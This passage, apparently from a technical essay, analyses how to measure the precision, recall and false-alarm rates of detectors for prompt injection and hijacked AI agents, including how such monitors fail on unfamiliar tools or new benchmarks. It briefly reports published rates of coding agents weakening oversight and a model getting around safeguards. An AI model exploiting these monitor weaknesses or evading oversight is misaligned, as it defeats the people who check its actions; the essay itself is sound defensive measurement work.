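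Two other methods give similar results. One calculates precision from the worst limits of the two Wilson intervals (recall 0.874, FPR 1.96%) and from the best limits (recall 0.950, FPR 0.51%). The resulting interval is slightly wider because it assumes that both estimates are too favorable, or both too unfavorable, by the full amount. The other method simulates many plausible pairs of recall and FPR, calculates the precision for each pair and keeps the middle 95%. The simulated values below come from the beta distributions behind the Jeffreys intervals.

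| Method | Precision at a 1% attack rate | Precision at a 0.1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.32 to 0.65 | 0.044 to 0.155 |
| Limits of the Wilson intervals | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Simulation | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.047 to 0.163 |

More than 99% of the variance comes from the eight false alarms. With 2,000 attacks instead of 200 and the same recall, the logit interval at a 0.1% attack rate would still run from 0.044 to 0.155. With 8,000 benign sessions and 80 false alarms instead of 800 and 8, it would narrow to between 0.069 and 0.103. A tester who wants to know precision at a low attack rate should therefore collect more benign sessions. If those sessions share templates, the tester should also multiply the last two terms of the variance by the sessions' design effect.

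van Zaane and colleagues preferred the bootstrap. They compared six methods on samples drawn from a study of patients with suspected blood clots, and the logit method's coverage was somewhat too low, especially for a test that was positive in about 70% of patients. The bootstrap was only slightly better, and detectors present a different problem because their false alarms are rare. Resampling the 800 benign sessions usually gives between 3 and 14 false alarms, and the bootstrap interval at an attack rate of 0.1% is roughly 0.05 to 0.20. With only one or two false alarms in the test, many of the new samples would contain none and would have a precision of 1.

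With no false alarms, the logit method fails too, because it divides by zero. Mercaldo and colleagues offer an adjusted version that adds 1.92 to each of the four counts, but its average coverage in their simulations was only 92%. The R function described in Schaarschmidt's *BDtest* switches to this version when the table contains a zero. With no false alarms in 800 sessions and the recall unchanged, the adjusted interval at an attack rate of 0.1% runs from 0.085 to 0.61, even though a test without false alarms can't rule out a true FPR of zero, which would mean a precision of 1. The limits of the Wilson intervals make more sense here and give a range from 0.15 to 1.

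These intervals apply to one stated attack rate. They do not include uncertainty about the attack rate itself, which may be much larger.

### When low precision is acceptable

A detector with a precision of 8% may still be worth running. At an attack rate of 0.1%, an analyst has to review about 12 alerts to find one attack, which takes an hour at Erbacher's rate. At 0.01%, the analyst has to review about 110 alerts, which takes nine hours. Erbacher puts the average cost of a successful attack at $3.92 million, a figure from a 2019 study of data breaches. If a missed attack cost even roughly that much, finding one would be worth nine hours of work.

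Most missed attacks probably cost far less. A hijacked agent might forward a company's customer records or only add an unwanted link to a summary. Reviewing an alert is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the loss the review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. At a precision of 0.084, the average attack must cost more than 12 reviews to justify reviewing each alert. This assumes that the review comes early enough to prevent the damage.

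An operator can't choose a threshold from precision alone either. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the invented detector's recall to 0.80 and its FPR to 0.125%. On 100,000 sessions with 100 attacks, the two settings compare as follows.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 8 | 999 | 8% |
| Stricter | 80 | 20 | 125 | 39% |

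The stricter threshold has almost five times the precision and requires 886 fewer reviews, but it misses 12 more attacks. It is the better choice only if missing one attack is less harmful than doing about 74 extra reviews.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, combine a detector's trade-off between recall and false alarms with the costs of its errors to find the setting with the lowest expected cost. In *A Decision Analysis Method for Evaluating Computer Intrusion Detection Systems* (2004), they argue that a detector's value depends on those costs and on how hostile its environment is. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2005), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, study expected cost alongside precision, which they call the Bayesian detection rate, and weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each. Expected cost is the better basis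 for a decision when the operator can estimate the costs. A published report has readers with very different costs, so recall, the FPR and the counts are more useful to them than a single cost figure.

The simple comparison of costs also assumes that somebody reviews every alert. At an attack rate of 0.1%, 100,000 sessions produce 1,091 alerts, which take 91 hours to review. If that is one day's traffic and the company has three analysts working eight hours each, they can review only 288 of them. If they picked alerts at random, they would find about 24 of the 100 attacks, so the combined recall of the detector and its reviewers would be 0.24 instead of 0.92. They would find more by starting with the highest-scoring alerts, if those are more likely to be real. Axelsson believed that an officer who sees mostly false alarms learns to ignore all of them, even when there is time to check each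 one.

If the detector blocks sessions automatically, no one has to review its alerts, but false alarms disrupt users. How much that matters depends on what the detector interrupts. As Ho and colleagues point out, more false alarms may be acceptable when the result is a call back to confirm a large bank transfer than when routine calls are blocked. They also suggest running the checks only for high-stakes decisions, since attacks are likely to make up a larger share of those cases. If 1% of the sessions in which an agent is about to send money were attacks, the invented detector's precision there would be 48%. However, a detector that ran only in those sessions would miss any attack that does its damage elsewhere.

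### Adding a second check

Operators often try to raise precision by passing each alert to a second detector and keeping only those it also flags. Suppose the second detector has the same recall and FPR as the first, and their errors are independent. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 85 of the 92 true alerts and only 10 of the 999 false ones. Precision would rise from 8% to 89%, while combined recall would drop from 0.92 to 0.85. The second check multiplies the odds that an alert is true by another factor of 92.

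The two detectors' errors are unlikely to be independent, though. Many of the benign sessions that fool the first detector will be hard negatives, such as an e-mail from a manager that is full of legitimate instructions, and these may fool the second detector for the same reason. If the second detector makes exactly the same errors as the first, it confirms every alert and precision stays at 8%. If it still confirms 92% of the true alerts but also 30% of the false alarms, precision rises to only 22%.

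| Share of false alarms that the second check confirms | False alerts left | True alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 85 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 85 | 46% |
| 30% | 300 | 85 | 22% |

The operator therefore needs the second detector's FPR on benign sessions that the first detector has already flagged, not its FPR on ordinary benign sessions. The invented test contains only eight such false alarms. Even if the second detector cleared all eight, the Wilson interval for this FPR would run from 0 to 32%, and precision could still be as low as 21%. To estimate the FPR more precisely, the tester has to run the first detector on many more benign sessions, collect its false alarms and run the second detector on them.

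## Where does a realistic attack rate come from?

The precision formula needs an attack rate, which operators rarely know. The most direct way to estimate it is to draw sessions at random from live traffic, have people label them, and divide the number of attacks by the number of sessions.

### Labelling a random sample

If one session in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 sessions contains one attack on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. Finding exactly one gives a Wilson interval for the attack rate of 0.018% to 0.56%. Over that range, the expected precision of the invented detector (recall 0.92, FPR 1%) rises from 1.6% to 34%. With 100 attacks in 100,000 sessions, the interval would narrow to 0.08% to 0.12%, but at Erbacher's 12 reviews an hour, labelling that many sessions would take one person about four years.

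A small sample can still rule out high attack rates. If reviewers find no attacks in 1,000 sessions, the upper limit on the attack rate is 0.38%. Even at that rate, the detector's precision would be 26%, so the operator already knows that most alerts will be false.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and these matter more when attacks are rare. At a true attack rate of 0.1%, reviewers who mistake one benign session in a thousand for an attack will roughly double the estimated rate.

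The sample also has to come from all of the traffic. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) studied false claims on six platforms in four European countries. Fact-checkers labelled about 3,000 posts per language, and the researchers calculated Wilson intervals for the share that contained misinformation. But only LinkedIn had supplied random posts. Posts from the other five platforms came from searches for about 100 keywords per language, half of them ambiguous or related to misinformation. The researchers resampled the keywords and found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts. A company can avoid this problem by sampling its own logs, as long as they include sessions that an earlier filter blocked.

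### Oversampling suspicious sessions

Reviewers find more attacks per hour if they label more of the sessions that look suspicious, but the operator then has to correct for that selection when estimating the attack rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this daily for posts that break its rules.

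Pinterest wants to know what share of all views go to such posts. An existing safety model has already given most posts a risk score, and posts without one get a typical score so that new material isn't left out. In the basic version, the chance p of drawing a post is proportional to its views multiplied by its score. A language model that can read images then labels the drawn posts, and people check a random part of its work. The estimate is

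share of views = Σ(C × Y/p) / Σ(C/p)

Here C is the number of views, and Y is 1 if the post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by p undoes the oversampling, because a post that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The risk scores therefore affect which posts get labeled but don't bias the result, though poor scores make the interval wider.

This raised the share of violations among the labelled posts by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the average rate.

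A simpler version for the invented detector has only two groups, flagged and unflagged sessions. Of 100,000 sessions with 100 attacks, the detector flags 1,091, of which 92 are attacks. The 98,909 unflagged sessions contain the other 8. Suppose reviewers label 500 sessions from each group. The flagged sample will contain about 42 attacks. Each labelled session in it represents 2.18 flagged sessions, so the estimate is 92 attacks among the flagged sessions. A random sample of 1,000 from all sessions would have contained about one attack.

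The missed attacks are harder to estimate than the caught ones. In 96% of cases, the sample of 500 unflagged sessions will contain no attacks, and the estimated attack rate will be about 0.09%, which is slightly too low. If the sample contains one attack, that session represents 198 others, and the estimate rises to 0.29%. Even when the sample contains none, the upper limit on the attack rate among unflagged sessions is 0.76%, or about 750 missed attacks.

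Dobi and colleagues warn that a few heavily weighted posts can distort the daily estimate when violations are very rare. They respond with larger samples, milder weights or weekly averages. If missed attacks tend to score just below the threshold, an operator can also label more sessions from that range.

### Correcting the flag rate

Operators already know what share of sessions their detector flags, but this flag rate depends on the detector as well as on the attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to the safeguards that hand some biology questions to a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced these interventions by about 85%. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. We can't tell from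 such drops whether misuse became rarer.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. The flag rate is made up of caught attacks and false alarms:

flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for the attack rate π gives

π = (flag rate − FPR)/(recall − FPR)

Since specificity is 1 − FPR, most papers give this as (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(recall + specificity − 1). In the invented test, the detector flagged 19.2% of sessions, so the formula gives 0.182/0.91, or 20%, which matches the actual share of attacks in the test.

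Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, used this correction in a study of skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load to learn a new task. They collected 42,447 skills from two online marketplaces in December 2025 and had 31,132 left after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. Their scanner flagged 26.1% of the remaining skills as vulnerable. To measure the scanner's errors, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. The scanner caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, a recall of 82.5%, and correctly passed 129 of the 137 benign ones, a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected rate is

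(0.261 + 0.942 − 1)/(0.825 + 0.942 − 1) = 0.265

The correction is small because the false alarms and the missed skills nearly cancel out. Most of the 26% aren't attacks. About half of the flagged skills had only minor weaknesses, such as not specifying an exact version of a program they depend on, and 5.2% of all skills had patterns that Liu and colleagues consider likely malicious.

Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2% for the corrected rate, which seems too narrow. They used the delta method, which estimates how errors in the inputs affect the result. For this formula, the variance of π is approximately

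[π² × Var(recall) + (1 − π)² × Var(FPR) + Var(flag rate)]/(recall − FPR)²

The last variance is negligible with 31,132 skills, and the paper omits it. With a recall of 52/63 and a specificity of 129/137, the interval for the corrected rate is 21.5% to 31.4%. The paper probably used the wrong sample size. It gives the recall a margin of 5.3 percentage points, which would be right for 200 vulnerable skills but not for 63. The Wilson interval for 52/63 runs from 71% to 90%, a margin of about 9 points. Using 200 for both recall and specificity makes the interval for the corrected rate 7.2 points wide, close to the published 7.1. The error doesn't change the paper's conclusion that a large share of skills have some weakness.

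### Why the correction fails for rare attacks

The variance formula multiplies Var(FPR) by (1 − π)², which is close to 1 when attacks are rare. Any error in the FPR then carries over almost directly into the estimated attack rate and can easily be larger than the rate itself.

Suppose the invented detector flags 1.2% of live sessions. The estimated attack rate is (0.012 − 0.010)/0.91, or 0.2%. But the FPR of 1% comes from only eight false alarms, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.51% to 1.96%. If the true FPR is 0.51%, the attack rate is about 0.8%. If the true FPR is 1.2% or more, false alarms could account for every flag, and there may be no attacks. At a flag rate of 19.2%, the same FPR interval would only move the estimate between 19.1% and 20.4%.

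When the flag rate is below the measured FPR, the formula gives a negative number. This happens in the agent skills study. Of the 200 hand-labelled skills, 37 contained prompt injection, and the scanner detected these with 78.4% recall and 89.2% precision. That implies three or four false alarms among the other 163 skills, an FPR of about 2%. Yet the scanner flagged only 0.7% of all skills for prompt injection, so the corrected rate would be below zero. Liu and colleagues report the uncorrected 0.7%. Replacing the negative estimate with zero would wrongly suggest that the marketplaces contain no prompt injections.

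More benign sessions would narrow the estimate. With 800 false alarms in 80,000 benign sessions, a flag rate of 1.2% would imply an attack rate between about 0.14% and 0.29%, allowing only for the uncertainty in the FPR. But those sessions have to resemble live traffic. The surest way to get them is to label a random sample of live traffic, which would also measure the attack rate directly.

### Reviewing only the alerts

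Many operators already review their alerts, which measures precision directly. In the example with 100,000 sessions, reviewers who check all 1,091 alerts find 92 attacks, a precision of 8.4%. They can't tell from this how many attacks the detector missed. The same alerts and precision could come from 100 attacks if the detector's recall on live traffic is 0.92, or from 200 if it is 0.46.

The attack rate is therefore

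π = flag rate × precision/recall

This formula works better than Rogan and Gladen's for rare attacks because it doesn't need the FPR. It still needs the recall on live attacks. Without that, the reviewed alerts give only a minimum attack rate, here 92 attacks in 100,000 sessions.

A separate source of known attacks can provide a rough check on recall. OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported through other channels, as well as some that nobody had reported. The check is rough because employees can report only what they notice, and those cases may also be easier for a monitor to detect.

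### Published rates and their units

Companies and researchers have published several rates for attacks, misuse and related events in 2025 and 2026. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the web for instructions aimed at language models. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of how much traffic would be affected by a restriction on using its model Fable 5 to develop other frontier models. Other figures concern agents that misbehave without an attacker. Anthropic gives one for its model Mythos 5.1, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives another for coding sessions in a public dataset.

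| Event | Rate | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions on the web | 8 per million | page | Khodayari and colleagues |
| Injected instructions on the web | 11 per million | host | Khodayari and colleagues |
| Prompt injection flagged in agent skills | 0.7% | skill | Liu and colleagues |
| Requests affected by the restriction on model development | about 0.03% | "traffic" | Fortune |
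| Mythos 5.1 getting around safeguards | under 0.01% | completion | Anthropic |
| Moderate-severity alerts about OpenAI's internal agents | about 10 to 100 per million | conversation | IT Brief UK |
| Coding agents severely weakening oversight | 1.9% | session | *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* |

These rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because they count different events. The OpenAI figure is about 1,000 alerts in "tens of millions" of conversations, and many came from staff deliberately testing the system. The 1.9% could also include false alarms. If 1% of all sessions were wrongly flagged, about half of the reported cases would be false.

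The web figures come from searching 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 suspicious phrases and reviewing the matches. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, so the true rate is probably higher. But many of the injections weren't hostile. Some site owners only wanted to stop AI companies from copying their text. Counting two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 injections, only 13 of which were attempts to steal data. In their experiments, models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, so a count of successful hijacks would be lower.

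A few sites also strongly influence the rate per page. The 9,676 affected pages in the main search belonged to only 285 hosts, so one site owner can add hundreds of pages at once. A rate per page also isn't a rate per visit, since agents don't choose pages at random. Counting views, as Pinterest does, would be more informative, but it requires data on which pages agents read.

Google ran a similar search on several monthly snapshots of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It does not report the counts or the number of pages searched each month, so readers cannot calculate a rate or an interval. The snapshots also leave out most social media.

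Fortune doesn't explain whether "traffic" means messages, conversations or something else, and the choice of unit can change the rate a lot. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1 is per completion, meaning a single model output. Suppose a session has 50 completions and a user runs 20 sessions a month. If 0.01% of completions are affected, scattered at random, then about 0.5% of sessions and 9.5% of users are affected each month. If the affected completions instead fill whole sessions, those figures fall to 0.01% of sessions and 0.2% of users. An operator whose detector judges sessions therefore needs to find a rate per session, or count how the events cluster before converting another rate.

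Some malicious items may also disappear before anyone counts them. Liu and colleagues excluded 17% of the skills they first collected because the pages no longer existed, and they suspect that malicious skills were more common among these. A company that bans attackers and deletes their sessions would underestimate its attack rate in the same way.

### When the rate is unknown or changes

An operator without a good estimate should report expected precision over a range of attack rates, as Ho and colleagues advise. The range should include every rate consistent with the evidence, even if the result is unflattering.

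It can be easier to work backwards from the precision the operator needs. At least one alert in ten is real if the attack rate is above 0.12%. Checking whether the rate is above that threshold takes less data than estimating it exactly. In a random sample of 10,000 sessions, finding 30 attacks would be enough, because the Wilson interval would start at 0.21%.

Attackers can change the attack rate at any time. If someone sends 1,000 additional attacks to a service that normally has 100 among 100,000 sessions, the attack rate rises to 1.1% and precision to about 50%. When the campaign ends, precision drops back to 8%, even though the detector hasn't changed. Slower changes affect precision less. A 32% rise in the attack rate, as in Google's data, would increase precision from 8.4% to only 10.8%. A published attack rate should therefore include the dates of the sample, and an operator who expects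 sudden campaigns needs to keep sampling.

An average rate can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 sessions involve only a company's internal documents and contain 9 attacks. The other 10,000 sessions, in which the agent reads e-mail from strangers, contain 91 attacks. With the same recall and FPR in both groups, the results are as follows.

| Sessions | Attack rate | True alerts | False alerts | Expected precision |
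|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 0.01% | 8 | 900 | 0.9% |
| E-mail from strangers | 0.91% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| All | 0.1% | 92 | 999 | 8% |

The overall precision of 8% describes neither group well. With separate figures, an operator who has time for only 200 reviews could check every alert about outside e-mail and find 84 of the 100 attacks. Attackers who learned of this rule might plant instructions in internal documents instead, so reviewers should still check a random sample of the sessions that involve those documents.

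## Do recall and false positive rate carry over from test to deployment?

Every expected precision calculated so far assumes that live traffic differs from the test only in its share of attacks. Under this assumption, attacks and benign sessions each have the same score distribution as in the test, so recall and FPR stay the same at every threshold. An operator who uses a single threshold only needs the share of each class scoring at or above that threshold to stay the same.

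It is reasonable to assume that recall and false positive rate carry over when a familiar attack becomes more or less common on the same service. The assumption is much weaker when a company runs a detector tested on a public benchmark on its own agents, whose tools, users and documents are different.

If the invented detector's FPR is 2% on live traffic instead of 1%, its precision at an attack rate of 0.1% is 4.4% instead of 8.4%. If the FPR stays at 1% but recall halves to 0.46, precision also falls to 4.4%, and the detector misses 54 attacks in every 100 instead of 8.

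### Ordinary and hard negatives

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors of hijacked agents on two very different benchmarks. A compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generated the sessions in AgentDrift, which cover e-mail, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Of the 12,536 sessions, 5,536 contain a hijack, 1,500 contain a failed attack, 4,000 are ordinary benign sessions and 1,500 are hard negatives (benign sessions that resemble attacks). AgentDojo's sessions are recordings of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers dropped very short runs, which left 2,294 compromised and 392 benign sessions.

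They trained several kinds of detector:

- a behavioural regression that uses ten features, such as the length of the session and of the tool outputs
- a combined regression that also counts how often the agent called each tool
- a small recurrent neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls
- a step model that reads a numerical representation of each step
- a word model that reads the full text of the session

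Their thresholds, as mentioned earlier, caught 80% of the attacks in the training data.

On AgentDrift, the combined regression had an AUROC of 0.879, so a random hijacked session outscored a random benign one 88% of the time. By the published rates, it caught 641 of the 831 hijacked sessions in the test pool and raised false alarms on 158 of the 825 benign ones, for a precision of 0.80. The expected precision falls to 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, or about 12 false alerts for every true one, and to 0.004 at a 0.1% attack rate.

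These figures assume that benign traffic has the same make-up as the test pool, in which 27% of the benign sessions were hard negatives. The detector flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary sessions.

| Benign sessions | Flagged | FPR | Expected precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 71/600 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Hard negatives only | 87/225 | 0.387 | 0.039 |
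| Both, as in the test | 158/825 | 0.192 | 0.076 |

The choice of benign sessions alone therefore changes precision threefold. At the mixed pool's FPR, the attack rate would have to rise from 1.0% to 3.2% to change precision as much. An operator who knows the exact attack rate could still badly misjudge precision without knowing how much benign traffic looks like an attack.

The false positive rate depends on what the agents read. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false positives on 5.7% of benign retrieved texts. Most of the wrongly flagged texts contained language that resembles instructions, such as descriptions of system commands in technical documentation. A company whose agents read software manuals should expect more false alarms than one whose agents read restaurant reviews.

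### New tools

An agent's tools also change over time, and a detector that learned from tool names may encounter names that were not in its training data. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test sessions and left everything else unchanged, including the thresholds.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | FPR, all tools known | FPR, no tools known |
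|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

The network was the best of the three detectors with familiar tools but the worst with unfamiliar ones. The behavioural regression doesn't use tool names, so hiding them didn't affect its results. The rankings began to change when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools, which could easily happen when a company builds its own.

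The network represents every unknown tool with one special token. No training session contained that token, so the network never learned how to handle it and tended to treat it as a sign of an attack. Replacing a random 20% of tool names with the token during training largely fixed this. The retrained network's FPR stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many names the researchers hid, and its AUROC was 0.794 when every tool was unknown.

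Such training does not solve the problem in general. The step model can process unfamiliar tool names, and its FPR on ordinary test data was 0.001. But leaving one subject area out of the training data and testing on it raised the FPR to 0.046 for medical tasks, 0.049 for coding and 0.106 for web tasks. In banking, the threshold was too strict instead, and recall fell to 0.345. An operator who relied on the original FPR would expect one false alarm per thousand benign sessions but get about a hundred on web tasks.

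### From one benchmark to another

The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The combined regression flagged 22.5% of the compromised sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be 2%, the same as picking sessions at random. Its FPR had hardly changed from the 19% on AgentDrift, so checking only the benign sessions would not have revealed that recall had dropped from 0.77 to 0.23.

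The word model did even worse. It had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and no false alarms in the test pool, but on AgentDojo it flagged nothing and so missed all 2,294 compromised sessions. It had apparently learned how AgentDrift's sessions were written. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary benign training sessions but only 5% of the hijacked ones.

Detection is possible on AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo and tested on other user tasks from it. The word model again scored highest, and its score again probably meant little, because five fixed attack strings appeared in nearly every compromised session and in no benign one.

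One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did rank the sessions well on both benchmarks. It uses a language model to check whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Its input includes the agent's actions but not the tool outputs, and it was not trained on either benchmark. The researchers ran it with two language models and used its own yes-or-no decisions.

| Language model | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Expected precision at a 2% attack rate |
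|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 |

Recall hardly varies in this table, while the FPR varies by a factor of eight. On AgentDojo the two versions have nearly identical AUROCs (0.930 and 0.934), but one's precision would be more than three times the other's. Someone who tested the Claude version only on AgentDojo would expect about a third of its alerts to be real, but on sessions like AgentDrift's, about a twentieth would be.

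Hard negatives could explain much of that gap. The Claude version flagged about 258 of AgentDrift's 825 benign sessions. If these included all 225 hard negatives, it flagged about 33 of the 600 ordinary sessions, or 5.5%, close to its rate on AgentDojo.

The 0.320 figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.59, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign sessions. The benign pool was small partly because the researchers removed runs with fewer than two tool calls, which excluded 236 benign runs but only 70 compromised ones. Meta had also evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so the monitor's instructions may suit that benchmark unusually well.

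The results are good evidence that recall and FPR can change drastically between data sets, but they don't tell an operator how much either will change on a particular service. AgentDrift is synthetic, and its tools differ completely from one subject area to the next, which exaggerates the problem of unfamiliar tools. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and source of sessions, so the study doesn't show which difference made the trained detectors fail. No attacker in the study adapted to a detector, and only the monitor's analysis followed a plan fixed entirely in advance.

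### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical tests have the same problem. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* that a test can look better than it is if the study doesn't include a broad enough range of both sick and healthy patients. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some tumours produce.

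Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe an early study that found raised CEA in 35 of 36 people with advanced bowel cancer and much lower levels in healthy people. These two groups were the medical equivalent of obvious attacks and easy benign sessions. When later studies included patients with earlier cancers, other cancers and other bowel diseases, the test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening. The Wilson interval for 35/36 runs from 86% to nearly 100%, but it applies only to patients like the original 36, so nobody could have foreseen the drop from it.

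Doctors call this variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are a matter of degree, and that a test is most likely to be wrong about people close to the cutoff. The test's error rates therefore depend on how many such people a study includes.

They illustrate the consequences with a family doctor who reads two hypothetical studies of a test for bacterial infection. The first compared infected patients from a hospital clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the second tested the general population.

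| Study | Sensitivity | FPR | Precision when 10% are infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinics | 97% | 3% | 78% |
| General population | 72% | 8% | 50% |

The doctor correctly uses a prevalence of 10% in both calculations, but that cannot fix the first result, because that study measured sensitivity and FPR on the wrong patients.

*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests from 552 meta-analyses. Studies with a higher prevalence tended to report higher sensitivity and lower specificity. In the highest quarter of prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times as high as in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 10% in the lowest quarter would therefore have a sensitivity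 of about 85% and an FPR of about 19% in the highest. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data discussed the spectrum effect as a possible influence on accuracy.

These medical averages are a good reason to doubt that recall and FPR are constant, but they can't be used to correct a detector's results. If they held for detectors, going from a test with many attacks to traffic with few would lower recall slightly but halve the FPR, and precision would be better than the formula predicts. But Murad and colleagues excluded studies that had selected sick and healthy people separately, which is how most attack tests are put together. In the studies they kept, a high prevalence often meant that doctors had already referred the suspicious cases, so the healthy patients were hard to tell from the sick ones. A tester who mixes 200 attacks with 800 easy benign sessions gets a high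 prevalence without the difficult cases.

### False positives on real traffic

Anthropic has published two measurements from live use of classifiers that stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the classifiers raised the share of refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later system that flagged 0.05% of live traffic in shadow deployment, where it scored real conversations without blocking any. That is 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges, compared with 380 additional refusals from the older system.

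A flag rate includes correct flags as well as false ones, but it is an upper limit on the FPR of any detector whose recall is above its FPR. Leaving aside sampling error, the later system's FPR on that traffic was therefore at most 0.05%, and Anthropic could establish this without labelling any conversations.

We can't tell from these figures whether a rate measured on a benchmark carries over to live use. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of some earlier classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 0.05% comes from a different system, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

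*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a contest in which people attempted prompt injection against an e-mail assistant, allows a more direct comparison. The organizers tuned four defences to an FPR of about 5%, then ran them with the same settings on 1,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron. Three of the defences had FPRs of 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7%, and the Wilson interval for each includes 5%. The fourth, a text classifier, raised no false alarms, so its Wilson interval runs from 0% to 0.4%.

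So the FPR carried over in three cases out of four. In the fourth, the threshold raised far fewer false alarms than intended, so it may be stricter than necessary and miss attacks that a lower one would catch. The Enron e-mails are also an easier test than a modern inbox in one respect, because they date from two decades before AI assistants became common and contain no legitimate instructions to them.

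### Checking a detector on local traffic

Before launch, an operator can estimate the FPR on live traffic by running the detector in shadow deployment and reviewing only the flagged sessions. Suppose the detector flags 109 of 10,000 live sessions, and reviewers find 9 attacks and 100 false alarms. About 9,990 of the sessions are benign, and a few missed attacks would barely change that number. The FPR is therefore 100/9,990, or 1.0%, with a Wilson interval from 0.8% to 1.2%.

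The operator should report the FPR separately for each class of benign session, since the mix of classes can change after the test. Some datasets already allow this. Biswas uses NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections, and *Passing the Test You Trained On* separates 7,504 items of general text from the benign tool outputs.

Suppose that 40 of the 800 benign sessions in the invented test were hard negatives and that they caused 6 of the 8 false alarms. The FPR is then 15% on hard negatives (6/40) and 0.26% on ordinary sessions (2/760). A reader can combine the two rates to get the overall FPR for any mix of hard negatives and ordinary sessions.

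| Hard negatives among benign sessions | FPR | Expected precision at a 0.1% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 5%, as in the test | 1.0% | 8% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3% |

A test with only 40 hard negatives gives a rough estimate. The Wilson interval for 6/40 runs from 7% to 29%. At a hard-negative share of 20%, that uncertainty alone means the precision could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5%. A tester with time to collect more benign sessions should spend much of it on hard negatives.

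Recall also needs to be broken down by type of attack. The three detectors that Biswas tested at fixed thresholds missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack. Lowering the thresholds slightly would not have helped much, because the detectors gave the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1% or less. Recall falls further when attackers adapt to a detector. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new attacks to get around defences that used to work.

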